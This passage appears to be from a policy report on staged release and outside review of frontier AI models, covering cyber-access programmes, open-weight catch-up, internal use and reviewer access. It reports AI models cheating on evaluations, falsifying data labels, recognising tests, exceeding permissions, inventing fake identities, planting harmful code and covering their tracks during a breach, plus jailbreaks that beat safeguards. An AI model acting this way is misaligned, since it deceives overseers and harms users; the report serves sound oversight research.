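Open-source projects had a harder time keeping up. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them, and by May 22 it had reported about 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also fell behind, and by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws it had found, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

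The security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on November 2 Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. In the preceding eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 4,866 flaws were still waiting with maintainers. By these counts, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

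The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic's dashboard has shown more patched findings than its ledger. In September, Patrick Garrity, who does VulnCheck's analysis, noticed 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). At the end of November, Anthropic counted 629 patched out of 5,087, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger also leaves out a large part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it doesn't include the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. VulnCheck's numbers are therefore good evidence of a backlog in open-source software, but they can't show that Glasswing as a whole achieved little.

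Many of the findings are also less serious than they first seemed. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity, Poireault writes. Each false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real one.

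Perhaps the most worrying figure in the ledger is the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. Some of the increase may come from bookkeeping, since the company updates the ledger in occasional large batches. But if other people are finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too, and every week that a flaw waits for review shortens the head start.

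Anthropic reached the same conclusion in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From January 2027, it will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. It says different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for three months. The shorter deadline makes sense for a company with paid security staff, but may be hard on a volunteer who already has a hundred reports to read.

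### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI released its general models to everyone, with safeguards, and limited access to versions that refuse less. It began a pilot on February 5, 2026, which it described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company reasoned that a request to find flaws in code could come from the code's owner or from a thief, and that a filter that blocks the thief will also obstruct the owner. If OpenAI knows who is asking, it can relax the filter for the owner.

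In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave those in the highest tiers a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare and Goldman Sachs among the early participants. OpenAI also gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test.

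Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) defends the approach on grounds of fairness, saying it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective checks of identity and use, which it could increasingly automate. With such checks, it can also vet far more people than a company that chooses partners one at a time.

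OpenAI has kept the permissive versions restricted through three generations of the model. In August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes some filters around the general model, while Red provides a version trained for security work. In an internal test with advanced requests, such as getting around a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). OpenAI had also limited the initial release of the general model, GPT-5.6, in that case at the US government's request.

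Because of the jump from 2% to 95%, a great deal depends on how OpenAI vets users and what it does afterwards. The company checks identities, monitors use and, since September, has required individual users to log in with a hardware security key. But OpenAI concedes on its *Request Daybreak Access* page that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A verified employee can still turn dishonest or lose control of an agent.

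OpenAI reports many more fixes than Anthropic. According to its *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked over 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, and software had classified more than 500,000 as fixed. These numbers aren't comparable with Anthropic's ledger because they cover findings that customers could repair in their own code, and OpenAI doesn't say how many were serious. OpenAI agreed that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. It began paying security researchers to check reports and patches before they reach open-source maintainers, and the projects accepted dozens of patches in the first five days.

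The two companies' methods have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its own verification programme into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### How long does a head start last?

Anthropic's head start lasted less than five months. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it said was nearly as good at coding and cybersecurity as the best public American models, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai also staged its release, testing the model with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

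GLM-5.3 seems close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

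Future head starts may be shorter. AISI, the British institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, in February, which fits AISI's estimate.

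A four-month lead is enough to patch a browser, since Mozilla did it in weeks. It is much too short for a water company that must shut down equipment to replace its software, or for a volunteer with a long queue of reports. The delay helps more if the developer gives access first to the people who need the most time to act, and funds repairs as well as the search for flaws.

So far the end of the head start hasn't led to a visible disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and attackers don't usually announce which model they used. It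 may also mean that defenders had already fixed the most important flaws.

Z.ai's two weeks of testing could only help it decide whether to publish the weights, since it can't recall them afterwards. A developer that intends to publish weights can stage every step before publication, and should probably take longer than two weeks to do so.

### Who gets in, and who profits?

Staged access favours organisations that the developer already knows. Many of Glasswing's first partners were among the richest companies in the world, while a small hospital that depends on old software had no comparable help. Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, but after the June expansion it had admitted about 200 organisations, well under 1%. Choosing large partners makes sense because a fix in Microsoft's or Apple's code protects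 everyone who uses it. But those fixes don't help people whose software comes from other suppliers, and early access gives the chosen companies an advantage over smaller competitors.

Giving more organisations access makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they didn't use it for cybersecurity and that Anthropic opened an investigation. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can cut off an intruder it knows about, but the group had reportedly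 been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story.

Restricting a release can also be good advertising, because refusing to sell a product makes it sound powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Critics had accused OpenAI of similar hype over GPT-2.

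Schneier is right about the missing details, and Garrity's work on the ledger shows why they matter. But Schneier goes too far in dismissing the model itself. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla's results also came from real software. A company can restrict a model because it is dangerous and also benefit from the publicity, so its motive is hard to establish. Outsiders can learn more from whether the company publishes results that let them check its claims and whether it widens access on schedule.

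### Should the strongest models stay inside?

In November 2026, people at the leading companies were discussing whether some models should never go beyond the first stage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models they had built. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

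Under one version of the first idea, a company would keep the model and sell products made with it, or let outsiders use it for particular kinds of work, such as mathematics. The public would get some of the benefits. For example, an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and anyone can read a proof without access to the model. Criminals couldn't send the model requests, and rivals would find it harder to copy.

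Staged release protects people from misuse by customers, but not from the model's own behaviour or the people who control it. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic said it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

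Anthropic's answer is correct, and the company's own record supports it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned at a briefing in Washington on September 29 that companies often lack safeguards for their internal models. Chan said that these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name any.

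Internal use could also be staged. OpenAI already required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it for coding. A company could also limit how many agents run at once, or keep them off the internet until they have worked for a month without a serious alert. Monitoring is again the difficulty, because an internal model has no customers who might notice and report faults. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face breach had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan said the AI tools that investigators used to review those records were "super, super unreliable".

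## What does outside review add before a release?

Most of the evidence about a new model comes from the company that wants to release it. Outside reviewers can catch faults the company has missed, and have done so several times. They can also tell the public whether the company's safety claims are true, but this is much harder because they usually have only a few days, see only part of the evidence and need the company's approval to publish.

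### Who reviews new models?

Several small organisations specialise in different dangers, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. METR measures how much a model can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Irregular tests how well models can hack. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone work with dangerous viruses.

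Two government bodies also test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, covering hacking, other security risks and the strength of safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with developers and has focused on national security since 2025.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that an outside reviewer can tell a company something it didn't know. OpenAI's own hacking test had found no attacks on forbidden targets. But in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the exercise and invented fake identities to win over the project's developers. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging research on AI safety.

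Reviewers send their findings to the company, whose staff can fix any faults they reveal, pass the findings to the leaders who decide on the launch, and summarise them in the system card. The reviewers have no vote on the launch, and they may report very late. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on Friday, August 1, 2025, and OpenAI launched the model the following Thursday, leaving three full working days in between.

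### Testing a model, checking evidence and auditing a company

People use the term "external testing" for three different jobs. A reviewer can test the model, check the company's evidence about it, or audit how the company behaves.

METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol mainly tested the model, and it shows that even this can be hard. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours, more than its tasks can reliably measure, when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to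 11,400.

METR (2026) didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. So an independent test can lead to a judgement that depends partly on the company's own data.

A reviewer who checks a company's evidence asks whether its tests were well designed and support its conclusion. OpenAI chose this kind of review for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few outsiders have the equipment to retrain a model on the necessary scale. It published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review is limited because the company chooses what to hand over. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that,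 in an earlier case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful, but relying on it means trusting OpenAI.

An auditor of conduct would check whether the company does what it promises, including whether its monitors are running, whether staff act on alerts, and whether anybody loosened a safeguard to meet a launch date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* moves partway toward this kind of audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and gave METR more private information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. The report also covers the risks of the companies' internal use of AI, which a test of a finished product would miss.

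METR thinks it takes deep access to a company's systems to find out whether a model behaves well or has merely learned to evade its monitors, and that ordinary testing before release can't settle this. It found Sol's cheating slightly reassuring, because a company that detects and reports such obvious misbehaviour would probably also notice anything worse. In June it wrote that it might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which behaved better in most tests and was harder to monitor.

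### How long do reviewers get?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, says that a testing period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that reviewers often need at least that long for a substantially new system.

Companies have rarely given outside evaluators that much time. The table relies mainly on miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list and a person spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. The figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are consistent with what METR published about its access to each model, and the figure for Astra appears in OpenAI's system card.

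| Model and launch | Reviewer | Time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | 10–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with first access four weeks before launch | 15–20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | At most 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
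| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | At most 3 |

Only GPT-5 got the recommended 20 working days, and only if the count runs from METR's first access to the launch. Most of the other models got about a quarter of that time.

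The table probably isn't representative, because it includes only reviews whose length somebody published. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't say how long the review took, and the only figure for Google in miclchen's list is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Testers of the same model can also get very different amounts of time. METR had two or three weeks with o3, while the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week. OpenAI's outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, but staff reportedly squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week.

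### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second that Monday. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take "a significant amount of time" to develop, as miclchen quotes the card. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model without one on February 5.

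Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra seven months later, but this time it published its numbers with a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's simulated research task, and Astra almost never did so, but Apollo couldn't say what this improvement meant. It also couldn't compare how often the two models' reasoning raised the possibility of a test, because OpenAI hadn't let it see Sol's chain of thought.

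Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs of that one task in its three days, so reviewers need more time mainly to invent tests that the model won't recognise and to find out why a strange result occurred. Charnock and colleagues think that reviewers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

More time for review can delay a release, and it can also make the review outdated. A model can change a lot in four weeks, so reviewers who start early may describe a version that nobody will use.

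### Four-week reviews and two-week release cycles

A full review of 20 business days takes four weeks. On November 18, 2026, Google launched its fourth model in seven weeks. A single team reviewing all four models one after another would need 16 weeks. Even if it finished the first review on the day of the first launch, it would finish the last one 12 weeks later, and Google would have to launch its fourth model five weeks late.

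Google could avoid the delay by letting reviews overlap. At that pace, it would have an average of 1.7 models in each kind of review at any time. If four companies released models as quickly, the average would be about seven. With eight people on each review, thorough checks for biological risks alone would occupy about 55 specialists continuously, and checks for hacking and deception would need their own teams. The field doesn't seem to have nearly that many specialists.

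The remaining option is to review the first model in a family fully, then do a shorter review of what changed in each of the others. This makes sense when the models are nearly the same, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one underlying model with different safeguards. But a small update can introduce a serious fault. GPT-6.1 Astra was apparently a modest successor to a model that outsiders had already tested, and OpenAI cancelled it because it was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its permissions. A shorter review therefore has to repeat the behaviour tests, even if it can skip some of the slow capability tests.

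### How much should reviewers see?

Under the EU's Code, companies must give reviewers "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define this precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What reviewers can do | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without refusal training; switch filters off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
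| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model, see the probabilities it gives to possible words, and see how the filters respond | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and test the filters separately | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or when the launch depends on the result |

Reviewers also get more information at each level. At AL1 the company tells them which dangerous subjects its training data covered and how its safeguards work, at AL2 it describes its own testing methods in detail, and at AL3 it hands over full internal reports and transcripts.

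Deeper access can make up for some lost time. Reviewers who can see a model's word probabilities need far fewer attempts to estimate the risk of a rare answer than reviewers who can only send prompts. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that refusal training hides. White-box access is perhaps most valuable for the problem Apollo couldn't solve, because a model's internal activity may show that it is deliberately underperforming even if its answers and written reasoning don't.

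Neither kind of access fully replaces the other. A reviewer with three days won't have time to read a thousand pages of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues also found no sign that outside evaluators had ever tried white-box testing on a closed model, so the evidence for its advantages comes from research on open models.

They argue that frontier companies could provide AL2 today. This seems right about the model access, since companies have already offered most of the individual pieces, such as fine-tuning and word probabilities. It is more doubtful that companies can offer them for 20 business days before every launch.

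### What could go wrong with deeper access?

A company has good reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to its most valuable asset. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and someone soon posted the model's weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside review into seven categories, based on three workshops and consultations that together involved 39 experts. An attacker could steal the model, or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. Someone with permission to change the model could plant a hidden fault in it. Jailbreaks that testers find could reach criminals. The other three categories are ordinary security failures: accidental leaks, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after the review ends.

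The paper rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall, and sending it prompts as one of the least dangerous. But it finds some risk at every level, because even someone who can only send prompts can train an imitation on the answers. The ratings are the experts' judgements rather than measurements, and the paper calls them indicative.

Most of the proposed protections are standard practice in computer security. The company can keep the weights inside a sealed computing environment where reviewers can run tests but can't copy anything out. It can give each reviewer only the access a test needs, require hardware security keys, log what people do and make accounts expire automatically. Reviewers would accept background checks and promise to delete the data afterwards.

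These measures address most of the security objection but have drawbacks. A large institute can afford vetted staff and secure rooms more easily than a university group with four researchers, so strict rules may leave companies with fewer reviewers to choose from. Logging also lets the company see the tests. A developer that keeps the reviewers' prompts could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the following year's results. OpenAI says it offers not to retain reviewers' data when they need this, but theft is harder to spot without those records.

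Google supported the RUSI project, and staff from AI companies took part in the workshops. That may help explain why the paper concentrates on the risks reviewers pose to companies. It doesn't cover government regulators' access.

### How independent are the reviewers?

Money is probably the smaller problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A firm that lives on testing contracts still has a reason not to annoy its customers, even if its fee doesn't depend on a particular finding.

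Control over publication matters more. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, reviewers need its written approval before they publish research from the project, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model is confidential. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidential material and factual accuracy. One set of terms lets researchers publish freely about the public version, but that is possible only after the launch.

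METR is unusually frank about these limits. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and says their review didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

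There is no sign that OpenAI has abused this right, but outsiders would find it hard to tell, because a blocked report looks the same to them as a review that never took place.

#### The reviewer that missed a release

A company can also deny a reviewer access to a model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) points out that AISI had reported serious misbehaviour by the previous version, Mythos 5, only weeks earlier. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 events AISI found in its tests. In one event, an agent tried to slip harmful code into software that real people use, but a person rejected the code.

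The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing a critic, though it looks bad. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, which might explain the decision, although AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Whatever the reason for the decision, the public lost a useful check, because AISI could not find out before the launch whether that improvement was real.

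*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had checked them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

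*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration reversed its request in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and a foreign government.

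### Has outside review ever changed a launch?

Outside review has led developers to change their safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for almost any harmful request, in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launch and that its own outside red-teamers confirmed the fix. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its review ended before it could check the fix. Ticong reports that Anthropic has also changed its defences in response to government testers' findings.

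The closest thing to an outside veto came in May 2025, when Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the underlying fault. Apollo's advice may well have mattered, but Anthropic already had its own reasons to keep training the model, so it's hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

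There is no well-documented case of an outside finding cancelling a frontier release. OpenAI's own researchers found the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the clearest change it describes is to its method for testing gpt-oss.

Outside review may have more effect than this record shows. A company that knows AISI will attack its safeguards has a reason to strengthen them first, and nobody would count that as a changed launch. With little effort, companies could make the record much easier to judge by publishing each outside recommendation and their response for every model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

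### Three proposals for stronger review

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded an institute to promote the auditing of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. Their scale runs from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. (These assurance levels are separate from Charnock's access levels.)

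A grade would stop a company from presenting three days of testing as a full audit. Customers and insurers could also use it to judge how far to rely on the result. The higher grades are expensive because auditors would need to see private records, interview staff and return regularly, and the methods for the highest don't exist yet. A grade can also mislead buyers if they read AAL-1 as a mark of safety, because it describes only how thorough the audit was.

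Another proposal would protect people who test products without an invitation. Someone who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent looks the same as someone who wants to make one, so the company may ban the account or threaten to sue. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith, which lawyers call a safe harbour. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts include a similar clause and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours.

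A safe harbour costs little, and it would open testing to researchers whom no company would have chosen. The main drawback is that criminals would claim its protection too, so somebody has to decide who is acting in good faith, and a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own critics. A safe harbour also does little before launch, because uninvited testers can use only what is available to the public. It would be most useful in a staged release, when these testers could find a fault before the company releases the product to everyone.

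The most forceful proposal would require companies to give outside reviewers access, so that a company couldn't drop a reviewer or give one only a few days. The EU comes closest to this. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. The consequences of a bad result depend on who has the legal power to stop a launch.

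Compulsory access would put great strain on the few organisations that review models. If every developer had to book four weeks with them, their waiting lists would delay releases, and companies would be tempted to hire whoever was free. Governments would have to pay for more reviewers or limit full reviews to the models that most need them. Developers could help by giving reviewers checkpoints during training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o's red-teamers. Reviewers could then build their tests early and spend the final week on what had changed.

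## What would AI release look like under the rules of medicine, aviation or nuclear power?

METR or Apollo Research can tell an AI company that a model worries them, but the company can launch it anyway. A drug maker, an aircraft manufacturer or the owner of a nuclear plant needs a government agency's permission first. Critics such as David Robinson want AI companies to be as careful as these industries, but the industries' rules differ a lot, and only some would work for a frontier model. In the United States they are roughly as follows:

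| Product | What the maker must show | Who judges | Typical time | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Human trials in which the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | About 2 to 6.5 years of trials, then up to a year of review | Monitoring for rare side effects |
| Airliner | A design that meets detailed safety standards | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer | 5 to 9 years for a new type | Incident reports, crash investigations, grounding if necessary |
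| Nuclear plant | A design and an operator that can prevent accidents and contain any that happen | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Several years | Permanent inspectors, approval of major changes |
| Ordinary software | Usually nothing | The company | Hours to weeks | Monitoring and quick repairs |

### Medicine

Before testing a drug on people, its developer sends the FDA animal data and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to object. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, gives typical figures for what follows:

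| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| 2: Is it safe enough for a large trial? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3: Does it help patients? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Only 6% or 7% of drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. The FDA then approves a successful drug for a stated use, such as treating one kind of cancer, and traditionally wants evidence from two large controlled trials.

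Even a large trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in 1,000, so it could still affect up to 10,000 of the next ten million patients. Studies therefore continue after approval, in what the FDA calls phase 4.

AI companies could copy the control group fairly easily. Staged release tends to miss slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. A company could measure that harm directly by randomly giving half of a group of volunteers a new chatbot and the other half the old one, then following them all for six months. Companies could also copy the rule that someone outside the company approves the plan before anyone takes part.

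Approval for a stated use suits narrow products. By May 2024 the FDA had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for frontier models. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody could run two large trials for each. A regulator could require approval only for the riskiest functions, such as sending money or advising patients on medicines, and rely on ordinary tests for the rest.

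The timetable for drug trials wouldn't suit AI either. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so the results of a four-year trial remain useful. GPT-4 finished training in the summer of 2022. At the speed of drug trials, it would have reached the public between 2024 and 2029, and would have been obsolete by then.

Drug trials also reveal little about deliberate misuse, because the participants are trying to get well. Medicine deals with misuse separately, by requiring a prescription for dangerous drugs. Trusted access to hacking models works similarly, except that the company selling the model also decides who qualifies.

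#### Emergency authorisation

In an emergency, the FDA can allow a product on weaker evidence than usual. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a history published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, lists three conditions. It must be reasonable to believe the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative.

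This would be a sensible way to give defenders early access to a hacking model when attackers are about to get a similar one. It would seldom justify an early general release, because the previous model is already adequate for most users.

Regulators can end up using an emergency route very often, though. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 authorisations related to COVID-19 in about 13 months, or roughly one a day. The products ranged from ventilators to vaccines, and the kinds of evidence behind them varied. Some of the authorisations were mistakes. For example, the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID patients in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation 11 weeks later.

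### Aviation

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's safety standards. For an airliner, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that would cause one must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

Proving that by flying would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software has no such failure rate, so the FAA expects developers of critical software to write detailed requirements and trace the code back to them. Neither method works for a neural network, because it has no parts with known failure rates and no engineer wrote its parameters to meet a requirement.

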